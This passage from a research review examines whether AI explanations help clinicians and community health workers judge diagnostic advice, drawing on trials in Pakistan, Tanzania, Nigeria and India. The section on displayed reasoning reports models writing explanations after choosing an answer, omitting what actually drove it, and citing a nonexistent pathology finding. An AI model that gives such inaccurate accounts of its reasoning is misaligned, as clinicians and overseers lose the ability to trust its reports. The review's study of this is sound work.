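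Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues. Explanations, some written by language models, made lay people more likely to follow AI uncritically, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A clinical officer is probably closer to those physicians, and a community health worker may be closer to the lay people.

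The Korean experiment also suggests that a language model's accuracy depends on what people enter. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it had radiologists' descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o, an older model, was right in 27% when it had only the images. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap. A rural clinic has no radiologist to write such descriptions.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

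A language model generates each piece of text from the text before it, so its reasoning can affect its answer only if the reasoning comes first. In the sample output that Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 names metastatic melanoma of the eye in its first sentence and then lists supporting findings. The diagnosis is correct, but one finding is headed "Pathological Confirmation", while the case notes record only that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue and include no test result. In *Fool Me Once?*, the model also chose the finding first and then wrote text to fit it.

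Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may still omit what influenced that answer. The model's internal calculations contain far more than the text it prints. They can favour an answer from the start, and the model can then write steps that lead to it, as seems to have happened in the planted-hint experiment. Commercial products often show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so a clinician may not see a step or a statement of uncertainty that the full text included.

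Bolla and colleagues, who deleted cited concepts from exam questions, told their models to reason before answering and asked each model every question ten times. The models usually gave the same answer but rarely the same reasons. On average, two lists of cited concepts from the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, depending on the model. Two different models chose the same answer 81% of the time and shared 9% of their concepts. Differences in wording may explain some of the low overlap.

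Deleting a symptom that a model had cited changed its answer only 19% of the time, compared with 32% for an anatomical detail. Symptoms are most of what a village worker has to enter, so this would be a serious weakness if it also held for real patients. But typical symptoms overlap, so the test may again understate how faithful the reasons were. The model built for reasoning did best, changing its answer for about a third of the concepts it had cited, though its reasoning varied most from one attempt to the next.

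*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Across 3,033 combinations of a case and a model, the score for the written reasoning was always within three points of the score for the diagnosis, and the paper concludes from this that the models were not merely matching superficial patterns. That does not follow, because reasoning scored well if it resembled an expert panel's, and a model could write such reasoning after taking a shortcut to the diagnosis. The result is still encouraging, because if bad diagnoses usually come with bad reasons, a clinician who recognises the bad reasons can catch the bad diagnoses. But the scoring relied on the panel's reasoning, which a clinical officer working alone does not have.

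As Fok and Weld argue, a reason can help with a single patient even if it had no part in producing the advice. The danger is that after seeing many sensible explanations, the worker may conclude that the model examines cases as a careful colleague would, and stop checking.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

Written reasons have an advantage over saliency maps and factor scores because they can quote a guideline, which the worker can compare with the patient. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well physicians use such quotations. Their tool, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease, then shows an answer beside the passages it is based on.

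The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, worked in dermatology and answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the answer without the passages, so the experiment can't show how much the passages contributed. Some physicians may also have corrected themselves just because they had a second look.

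The physicians' judgements of the passages were related to whether CORA's answer was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The table shows what individual physicians did when only they or only CORA had the right answer.

| Physician's view of the passages | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
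|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer from CORA, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The passages could not really have supported those answers, but Chanda and colleagues think that many dealt with the right disease or drug without settling the question, which made CORA's answer look better founded than it was. They also cite research in which people reported more trust in a language model's answers when it gave citations, even randomly chosen ones.

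The 35% estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 17% to 53%. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since physicians already convinced by the answer may have been quicker to see support in the passages. Clinicians can also follow a language model's wrong advice even when it comes without sources, as doctors in Pakistan did in another experiment.

The opposite mistake, rejecting CORA's right answers, hurt the physicians' accuracy more. Where they saw no support, CORA was still right twice as often as they were, yet they adopted only 17 of its 50 right answers. A physician who always switched to CORA's answer would have corrected 171 wrong answers and replaced 48 right ones with wrong ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. That would be a poor rule in practice, because the questions came from public exam collections, which the underlying model may have seen in training. When Chanda and colleagues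 gave CORA questions from newer case reports, without answer options, it was right 62% of the time.

A tool can mislead a health worker even when it quotes a genuine source, such as WHO's chart for sick children. Suppose it advises home treatment for the feverish girl and quotes the chart's instruction for fast breathing. The quotation is accurate, but the instruction applies only to children without danger signs, and the girl has chest indrawing, which is one. A worker who checks only that the page exists will send her home. A safer screen would print the condition with the instruction: "Treat at home only if there is no chest indrawing. Have you looked?" Chanda and colleagues similarly propose that tools indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely concerns the same subject.

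Clinicians might also treat contradictory answers as a warning. Bolla and colleagues reworded the question about the newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect in three ways, without changing the facts. GPT-4o mini changed its diagnosis for one of the three versions. Across all the questions, the least accurate model they tested kept its answer after rewording only 49% of the time, while the most accurate kept its answer 90% of the time. A tool could rerun each case in different words and show the worker any conflicting answers. Matching answers would be only weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

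Readers may not notice contradictions in a tool's written explanations. The radiologists in Spitzer's study were no more cautious when the reasoning contained errors, and in *Fool Me Once?*, whether an explanation was correct affected participants less when it was text than when it was a saliency map. None of these experiments tested a screen that pointed out contradictions.

### Reasons that depend on the clinician's trust

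If written reasons mainly make people more willing to accept advice, a tool could show those reasons only to people who are too sceptical, and give people who trust it too much reasons to doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients from a list of symptoms.

The doctors were recruited online in the UK and the US, 20 for each version of the tool. Each doctor had 30 cases with four possible diagnoses. For each case, they chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's choice and stated confidence, and made a final decision. Then they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Without the AI, the doctors were right 74% of the time. The AI was a simulation, programmed to be right about 71% of the time.

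The doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they followed its advice. When they disagreed with the AI and their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Even at high trust, they rejected most of the wrong diagnoses, and overall they were more likely to reject a right diagnosis than to accept a wrong one.

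GPT-4o wrote three or four sentences supporting each possible diagnosis, including the wrong ones. One version of the tool showed this supporting explanation only when trust was below 5. Another showed a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, only when trust was above 8. The table gives the range of effects across the doctors' task and two versions of the lay task.

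| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted mistake | Underreliance fell 13% to 31% | Overreliance fell 10% to 23% |
| Underreliance and overreliance added together | Fell 9% to 38% | Fell 19% to 36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose 10% to 19% | Rose 8% to 20% |

These figures cover only decisions made when trust was low or high and the participant had first disagreed with the AI, so the effect on all decisions was smaller. The groups being compared may also have differed, because the explanations could change how much people trusted the tool in later cases. A version that combined both kinds of explanation did best on the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

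Another group of doctors saw the supporting explanation with every case. They made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw only the diagnosis and the confidence figure. This is close to a direct test of written reasons, since the simulated AI gave both groups the same quality of advice. But the researchers did not report a significance test for this difference, and another model, not the simulated AI, wrote the reasons.

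Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. The tool made participants wait 15 seconds when it showed a supporting explanation. In a separate test with lay people, a ten-second pause without any explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. A pause is much easier to build than a tool that generates arguments against its own advice, and it can't contain a false medical claim.

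The method would be hard to use in a rural clinic. The doctors learned the right diagnosis after every case, but a health worker who refers a child may never hear what the hospital found. Workers would also have to keep rating their trust, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it reliably from how recent cases had gone. Their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. A worker whose trust was neither high nor low would see no reasons, including the one that might have led them to go back and look at the girl's chest.

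## Experiments with health workers in low-resource settings

Researchers have tested AI advice with drug dispensers in Tanzania, doctors in Pakistan, physicians diagnosing tuberculosis in South African patients, and doctors, nurses and community health extension workers in Nigeria. These studies are closer to village practice than most of the hospital experiments. But none of them gave all participants the same advice and explained it to only some, so they provide evidence about AI advice but only indirect evidence about explanations.

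### A random tool that seemed reliable

In November 2022, Salim and colleagues showed eight Tanzanian dispensers an "AI" that picked answers at random, always contradicted the dispenser's first answer, and gave no reasons. After each final answer, the interviewer, a medical doctor, announced a "correct" answer that the researchers had arranged to support the tool, whether or not it was the true diagnosis.

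The dispensers rated the tool 4.4 out of 5 for performance, 4.5 for reliability and 4.75 for helping clinicians find the cause of an illness. Its suggestions were right 27.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four possible diagnoses in each vignette.

The dispensers had reason to trust the tool, because a doctor kept telling them that it was right. But their scores show that a reliability rating depends on the feedback workers have had, and in a drug shop they may get very little, since a customer who buys the wrong medicine may never come back. Politeness may also have raised the scores, because the dispensers had worked with the research team for a year and four of the paper's five authors belong to Elsa Health, a company that develops such tools. A high satisfaction score is therefore poor evidence that a tool is accurate or that its explanations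 help.

The ratings didn't match the dispensers' behaviour either. Dispensers kept their first answer in 55 of the 80 cases, switched to the tool's answer in 20 and chose something else in five. Salim and colleagues had expected dispensers to start following the tool consistently after hearing several times that it was right, but none did. They may have been thinking critically, or trying to prove themselves to the interviewer. They switched more often for conditions they rarely see, such as alcoholic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood after heavy drinking. Taking more advice on unfamiliar illnesses is sensible, but dispensers are also least able to notice when that advice is wrong.

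The switching rate of 25% is very uncertain. In the paper's table, one dispenser never switched to the tool's answer, one switched seven times out of ten (the paper's text gives 80%), and the other six each switched between one and four times. Without the dispenser who switched most, the rate would be 19%. Treating the eight dispensers as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 43%.

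A follow-up study could give half the dispensers an explanation with each suggestion. If dispensers in general vary as much as these eight did, the researchers would need about 34 per group to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point change in the switching rate.

Before they saw the tool's suggestions, the dispensers chose the right diagnosis in 25 of the 80 cases (31.25%). Salim and colleagues take this as a sign that dispensers need decision support. Dispensers probably do need it, but the vignettes make the need look greater than it is. A dispenser with five weeks of training might reasonably send a patient with emphysema or alcoholic ketoacidosis to a clinic without naming the disease, but the tablet didn't offer that option.

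### Three trials with doctors in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues have run three randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan, a country short of medical specialists. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested the effect of access to a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the effect of deliberately wrong recommendations. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a warning.

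All the doctors had training in AI beforehand. They worked through up to six vignettes, and reviewers scored their diagnostic reasoning as a percentage.

| | Access trial | Wrong-advice trial | Warning trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 58 | 44 | 72 |
| Comparison group | Conventional resources, no language model | Optional GPT-4o recommendations, no errors added | Optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, errors added to three of six |
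| Other group | The same resources and GPT-4o | The same, but with errors added to three of six | The same, with accuracy figures and a traffic light |
| Difference in score, in percentage points (95% interval) | +27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) | +7.6 (1.4 to 13.9) |
| Did the trial vary the reasons alone? | No | No | No |

In the access trial, doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and doctors without it scored 42.6%. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The doctors without GPT-4o had neither its advice nor its explanations, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

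Part of the 27.5-point gain may reflect fuller answers rather than better decisions. Doctors earned points for their diagnoses, for listing findings for and against each one, and for proposing next steps. Language models write such lists easily, so a doctor could raise the score by copying GPT-4o's reasons without understanding the patient any better.

Both groups in the trial had been trained, so it measured what access to GPT-4o adds for trained doctors. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) credits the improvement to the training, but only a comparison with untrained doctors could show what the training contributed.

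*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Training might explain why the Pakistani doctors gained so much more. But they also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve, and they used a newer model.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Even so, the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the model seems to have missed. An explanation that listed the findings the model had used might help in such cases, because a doctor could notice that an important one was missing, but none of the three trials tested this.

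### Wrong advice and a warning light

In the wrong-advice trial, doctors who received only GPT-4o's original recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received some with added errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the adjusted loss of 14 points implies an average loss of about 28 points on the flawed vignettes.

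The doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and were free to ignore the recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. The AI's errors could not have misled the rest, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who consulted them.

The 14-point loss overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Qazi describes the loss as relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group had GPT-4o's help with every case. Doctors who spotted every error and worked those cases out alone would still have scored lower than colleagues who had good advice.

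Doctors without a language model averaged 42.6% in the access trial, which gives a rough idea of what doctors in the wrong-advice trial would have scored without AI. If they had scored 84.9% with good advice on three vignettes and 42.6% alone on the other three, their average would have been about 64%, well below the 73.3% they actually scored. This doesn't show that flawed advice was better than none, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, but it does mean the wrong-advice trial hasn't established that flawed advice was worse. A third group without AI would have settled the question.

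*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's registration, describes the doctors as receiving recommendations, some with "deliberately flawed diagnostic information", but does not specify whether these included reasons. Both groups received the same kind of output, so the trial did not compare advice with and without reasons. If the flawed recommendations included reasons, these may have made the errors more convincing, as written explanations did in *Fool Me Once?*.

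The warning trial is closer to a test of explanations, because both groups received the same flawed recommendations and only one group saw extra information. That group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Their scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's. The researchers could have used the same design to vary the reasons given for the recommendations.

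A traffic light is quicker to read than a paragraph of reasons, and a worker who has difficulty reading can still use it. But it doesn't show what is wrong with the advice, so a worker who sees red still has to find the right answer. A green light on wrong advice could also make the worker less careful.

The trial may overstate how well such a warning would work in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other language models may detect an inserted error more easily than a mistake they would all have made. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, and the group received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it isn't clear which of them helped or how.

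### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

A study of chest X-rays also found a gap between assisted doctors and the model alone. In *CheXaid*, Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) developed a tool to diagnose tuberculosis in people with HIV, using X-rays and clinical information from 677 patients at two South African hospitals. Tuberculosis often looks unusual on these patients' X-rays, and radiologists are scarce where the two infections most often occur together.

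*Applications and prospects of artificial intelligence in the auxiliary diagnosis*, a review of tools for diagnosing tuberculosis, reports that an AI tool improved physicians' accuracy in a study that compared physicians working alone, physicians with the tool and the tool by itself. But physicians who used the tool were right only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the tool alone.

A patient either has tuberculosis or does not, so whenever the physician and the tool disagree, one of them is right. The 14-point gap means that physicians rejected correct advice in at least 14 of every 100 cases, and in more if they also rejected some wrong advice. This is underreliance, and an explanation that only persuaded them to follow the tool more often would have raised their accuracy.

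The study did not compare the same advice with and without an explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation would have closed the gap. The results also may not apply to a rural clinic without a laboratory, because the tool's clinical information included haemoglobin and white blood cell counts.

### What panel ratings can show

Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, studied workers with a wider range of training. They recruited 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos, Nigeria. Each worker answered 15 questions about subjects such as pregnancy, newborn care and contraception, which women had asked at an outreach event. They answered each question once with their usual resources and once with help from ChatGPT-3.5, for 1,080 answers in all. The study did not vary the explanations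 and has not been peer reviewed.

Three physicians and a nurse rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved ChatGPT. They gave the aided answers higher ratings on every measure. For the community health extension workers, the median rating rose from 3 to 4 for completeness, empathy and fit with the Nigerian context. The medians for accuracy and safety were 4 with and without ChatGPT, although the raters still scored the aided answers higher overall on both.

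The clearest gains were in how complete and considerate the answers were. The aided answers were longer, at about 120 words compared with 75 for unaided ones, which probably raised their completeness ratings and may have led the panel to suspect that ChatGPT had contributed. The raters agreed least about safety. Their agreement on it was 0.50 for aided answers and 0.44 for unaided ones, compared with more than 0.70 for their overall preference, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

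A panel that reads an answer can judge whether it would be useful to a patient, but not whether the worker understood it, so a worker who pasted ChatGPT's text without reading it would score as well as one who checked every line. The panel also had no patients to examine, whereas physicians in a study in Kano, Nigeria, saw the same patients as the workers. Answering a question about contraception is also a different task from deciding whether a feverish child needs hospital care.

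The workers' own ratings suggest that community health extension workers may be the most exposed to ChatGPT's mistakes. They found the questions harder than the doctors did (4.6 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 3.5), yet were less likely to say that they sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT (1.5 out of 5, compared with 2.7). They may have been right to agree, because the answers were mostly good. But Moosa and colleagues did not add deliberate errors, so they could not measure whether these workers would have noticed a bad answer. The workers as a whole rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.6 out of 5, about the same rating the Tanzanian dispensers gave a random picker.

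Eight non-clinicians from the company that ran the study compared some of the answers in pairs. They found the aided answer more trustworthy in 60% of comparisons. They also tended to find it more caring and easier to understand, but those preferences could have been due to chance. The aided answers scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula, at a level that requires about 13 years of schooling. Six of the eight evaluators had university degrees, so their opinions are a weak guide to how well a patient with little schooling would understand the answers.

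### Tests without a worker's decision

Many studies of language models in African primary care do not examine health workers' decisions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. They compared answers from five language models with those from local clinicians, and evaluators scored 524 question-answer pairs.

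The questions came from health workers, which is an advantage over American exam questions. But *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses the same collection, explains that the workers were simulating requests for help. They wrote in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, and one of the five models, Meditron-70B, could not answer in it. The benchmark can reveal such problems before anyone uses a tool, but not what a worker would do after reading an answer or whether an explanation would change that decision.

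*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes, and panels of physicians rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and suitability for the local context. A high score on such a test may overstate how well workers will do with the model's help. In both the Pakistani access trial and the South African study, doctors with a model's help did worse than the model alone.

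*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a planned study in Rwanda, in which researchers will record and transcribe consultations between community health workers and patients in two districts. The study would show how well language models perform with the incomplete information in an ordinary visit. It is observational, so researchers will not randomly assign explanations to workers.

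A PubMed search for experiments that randomly assigned AI explanations to community health workers found none among its seven results. Such experiments may still exist, because a single query can miss papers and computer scientists often publish this work in conference proceedings that PubMed does not cover. Researchers have interviewed community health workers in India about AI explanations, but interviews cannot measure whether the explanations improve their decisions.

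## What community health workers say about explanations

Interviews can uncover misunderstandings that a trial would miss, such as a worker mistaking "95% confidence" for a body temperature. They also record what workers expect to do with a tool, though they may do something else in a family's home.

For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh by phone. Each had watched a short video in which a worker scanned a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnosed pneumonia. The study shows what beliefs workers might bring to an AI explanation, though it did not test explanations.

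None of the 21 community health workers knew what AI was. After watching the video, nine guessed that the app looked for signs such as the baby's breathing, and four compared it to a human brain. Some expected the app to detect other problems, such as hunger or cancer. Seventeen said they would trust it, although the video had warned that it sometimes made mistakes. A few reasoned that they could trust it because it was a machine.

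The health workers' plans for handling mistakes were contradictory. Six said that if the app disagreed with them, they would believe the app. But 15 were sure they would know when it was wrong, and would repeat the scan until it gave the diagnosis they thought correct. Only one considered that she might not notice a wrong diagnosis.

Workers who repeated the scan in this way would discard good advice as well as bad. Suppose a baby has pneumonia, the worker thinks it doesn't, and the app detects the disease in 80% of photos. If its errors in different photos are independent, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of three scans will miss the disease. A researcher who looked only at the last scan would then count the case as agreement, although the app had not changed the worker's mind. Okolo and colleagues suspect that most workers would not challenge the app. Interviews about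 an imaginary app cannot show whether workers would repeat the scan or accept the first result.

### What workers saw in the highlights

In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues showed explanations to 35 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh. Each worker photographed a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow to simulate jaundice. A tablet app then displayed a diagnosis and two saliency maps. The app did not use a real model, and the researchers had chosen the diagnosis in advance.

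The maps were simplified versions of those produced by two common methods. One imitated LIME, which marks the regions of an image that most affected a model's output. The other imitated SHAP and put coloured squares on three copies of the picture, one each for mild, moderate and severe jaundice. Jaundice spreads down the body as it gets worse, so the maps marked the hands and feet for a severe case, and the shoulders, trunk, arms and legs for a moderate one.

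All the workers struggled with the maps. These are some of their readings:

| On the screen | Intended meaning | How some workers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch on the body | This area influenced the diagnosis | This part of the baby has jaundice |
| Grey face | The face mattered little | The baby has darker skin |
| Three babies labelled severe, mild and moderate | The app's evidence for each diagnosis | One baby recovering or getting worse |
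| Pictures of different sizes | The largest is the likeliest diagnosis | Children of different ages |
| "95% confidence" | How sure the app is | A temperature of 95°F |
| −0.000010 | A score on the SHAP scale | 10 |

Only one of the 35 workers could use the colour bar that served as a key. A few said they understood the explanations, but their descriptions were far from the intended meaning and changed each time Okolo and colleagues asked. If the researchers had asked only "Did you understand?", they would have counted these workers as successes. They learned more by having workers interpret the screen aloud, though they did not score the answers or test any decisions.

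Some of the confusion came from the prototype. The researchers copied the SHAP scale from the software's documentation, so its numbers had no meaning for jaundice, and they ordered the pictures by the app's confidence rather than by severity. Public health posters had also taught workers that green means safe and yellow is a warning. The researchers tried pink, then replaced colour with outlines, shapes and labels. This helped a few workers, but most still mistook the marked areas for symptoms.

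That misreading might do little harm, because a worker who thinks the map shows yellow soles can look at the baby's soles, which is the kind of check that Fok and Weld consider useful. But she may trust the app over what she sees. When an explanation went against workers' intuition, they began to doubt their own knowledge of jaundice rather than the app. Okolo and colleagues also report that the explanations strengthened trust that was already high, but no group saw the diagnosis without an explanation, so the study can't show how large this effect was.

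The workers still wanted explanations, provided they could understand them, because they hoped to learn from them and use them to convince families. Much of the design advice is meant to prevent the misreadings by naming the symptoms behind a diagnosis, leaving out decimals and minus signs, and training workers to read what remains. Okolo and colleagues also suggest presenting the output as a prediction rather than a decision. The nearest Hindi word for "predicted" can also mean "prophecy", and one worker concluded that the app was uncertain and a doctor would make the actual diagnosis. She was more cautious about the app than most of her colleagues.

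Another suggestion is to build on what workers already do when a rapid test is inconclusive. If they repeat the test, the app would need a rule for when to stop, or workers might rerun the app until its answer matched theirs. The study did not test whether any of this advice leads to better decisions.

Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2024) tried a more active approach, "explorable" explanations that let ASHAs compare what they expect an AI to do with what it does. Watching the AI fail might correct the belief that a machine is never wrong. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) credits the approach with reducing overreliance, but gives no figures and does not mention whether workers' understanding was tested or judged from what they said. To support the claim, a study would have to show workers wrong advice and count how often they followed it, with and without explorable explanations.

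### The chatbot workers liked best

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) measured responses to wrong advice. They showed 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots. All four gave the same health advice, such as giving the BCG vaccine at birth, but three each added a different reason to believe it. One claimed that 84% of ASHAs in the area did this, another said that a fellow ASHA named Radhika had recommended it, and the third cited Health Department guidelines. These reasons are a kind of explanation, but not a faithful one, because the researchers made them up.

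Each ASHA first chose between the chatbots, two at a time. She then read four answers, two to routine questions and two about situations where the official guidance is hard to follow, and said whether she would follow each one. About half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and combine both kinds of question.

| Chatbot's voice | Comparisons won, out of 61 | Would follow right advice | Would follow wrong advice |
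|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 53 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Neutral | 22 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Health Department | 11 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

ASHAs accepted wrong advice most often from the most popular chatbot, the story (94%, 95% CI about 81% to 99%), and nearly always rejected it from the least popular, the department (8% accepted, 95% CI about 1% to 26%). The groups are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

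One ASHA read in a chatbot's answer that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and doubted it. But the chatbot added that an ASHA from her own health centre had given the same advice, so she agreed, thinking it might be an update she had missed in training.

Wadhwa and colleagues define overreliance as the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that ASHAs said they would follow. This measures stated intent, although the paper calls it behaviour, because the ASHAs were answering a researcher's questions about a mock-up. The researchers also did not ask what each ASHA would have done without the chatbot, so some who accepted wrong advice may have already believed the same thing.

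They think the department's formal tone produced this result by making ASHAs stop and compare the advice with what they knew. One ASHA described doing this. But the chatbots' wrong answers also differed in content. When a family resisted a hospital birth, the department's chatbot claimed that official guidelines told ASHAs not to insist. An ASHA could compare this with her training and see that it was false. The friendly chatbot said that a colleague had stopped counselling such a family. This may well happen, and an ASHA could not check it. The department's voice may have worked because ASHAs could check its claim. Testing the formal tone without mentioning guidelines would help separate the two explanations.

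Wadhwa and colleagues also conclude that the framings had stronger effects on difficult questions, but their numbers are too small to show this. Acceptance of wrong advice was higher on difficult questions than on easier ones with the story framing (16 of 16, compared with 18 of 20) and lower with the department framing (1 of 14, compared with 1 of 11).

Workers' preferences still matter, because a tool they avoid can't help them. ASHAs said they could ask the friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged, and some found the department's answers long and hard to read. But neither these preferences nor the Tanzanian dispensers' high ratings for a random tool show that workers can recognise bad advice.

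### How checking faded in the field

ASHABot is a chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions on WhatsApp, using GPT-4 and official documents. Ramjee and colleagues followed 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan who had access to it for three and a half months. At first, the ASHAs tested it with questions they could already answer. When unsure, they checked its answers against a handbook or asked a doctor or the auxiliary nurse-midwife who supervised them. The answers seemed right, so they gradually checked less often.

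Checking a tool less is reasonable if it is accurate, but the ASHAs may not have noticed the chatbot's mistakes. Before the launch, field staff judged about 3% of its answers inaccurate, and two doctors put its accuracy at 94% and 85%. It answered about 1,350 clinical questions during the deployment, so an error rate of 3% to 15% would mean roughly 40 to 200 inaccurate answers. In interviews with the 18 most active users, Ramjee and colleagues heard of only two answers that contradicted what an ASHA believed, and the chatbot was right both times.

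Both cases came from the ASHA who used the chatbot most. The chatbot advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but she believed they should be taken at night after food. She checked with her nurse-midwife, who shared her mistaken belief, and so she rejected good advice. Other ASHAs said that if the chatbot and their nurse-midwife disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot. They had seen nurse-midwives make mistakes, and the chatbot's welcome messages mentioned its partnership with the state health ministry. One remarked that "whatever the government says is correct".

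The ASHAs in the framing study had an average of 15 years' experience, and the questions came from their own training curriculum, so they could often recognise a false guideline. This makes the Health Department result harder to generalise, because the government's name might make wrong advice more convincing on an unfamiliar question.

ASHAs also acted on ASHABot's answers and passed them to patients. One gave an anaemic pregnant woman dietary advice from the chatbot during a home visit. Another had accidentally swapped two babies' vaccines. According to the chatbot, she could give the missed vaccines the following month, which relieved her. She said she would otherwise have kept visiting both homes to check on the babies. Ramjee and colleagues did not follow the babies or compare ASHAs with and without the tool, so they can't show whether such decisions were better than those made without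 it.

One of the most useful explanations was a simple transcript. When ASHABot couldn't answer a spoken question, it replied "I don't know" and showed what the speech software had transcribed. The software could confuse the Hindi words for "breathing" and "mother-in-law", an error an ASHA can spot without medical training. Seeing such mistakes made some ASHAs more careful, and a few stopped using voice messages for critical questions. Showing the transcript with every answer might help ASHAs catch misheard questions that the chatbot had answered confidently.

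The chatbot replied "I don't know" to 16% of clinical questions, which also prompted ASHAs to look elsewhere when the matter was urgent. But these replies increased ASHAs' trust, because they came to believe that the chatbot would either answer correctly or say it didn't know.

### Teaching, accountability and talking to families

Explanations could be useful even if they do not improve the decision at hand. Workers in the jaundice study hoped to use the app as a tutor. To find out whether workers learn from explanations, researchers could give some of them advice with explanations and others the same advice alone, then take the tool away and test both groups on new cases some weeks later. The test should include cases that would show whether workers had learned a false rule, such as that only the highlighted parts of a baby have jaundice. An ASHA who used ASHABot said it helped her answer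 questions at monthly training sessions. Trainers could score such answers to check whether the tool helps.

Explanations might also help a supervisor work out why a worker did not refer a sick baby. They would need to be faithful, because a plausible but false explanation could lead the supervisor to blame the wrong person. To test this, researchers could give supervisors case records with known faults, such as a wrongly entered symptom, a model error or a worker who ignored good advice. They could count how often supervisors found the fault with and without the explanation.

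Some workers in the 2021 interviews wanted the government to see from the app's data how hard they worked. But such records can also discourage workers from asking questions. One ASHA avoided asking ASHABot about domestic violence because she feared that a leak would harm the woman's family, and a nurse-midwife worried that others would learn what she didn't know. A study of accountability should therefore also check whether workers stop asking questions.

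Health workers use explanations partly to persuade families. Two women feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. An ASHA showed them ASHABot's answer that irregular periods were a temporary side effect, and both came for the injection the next morning. The answer was correct, but a convincing explanation of wrong advice might have persuaded them just as well.

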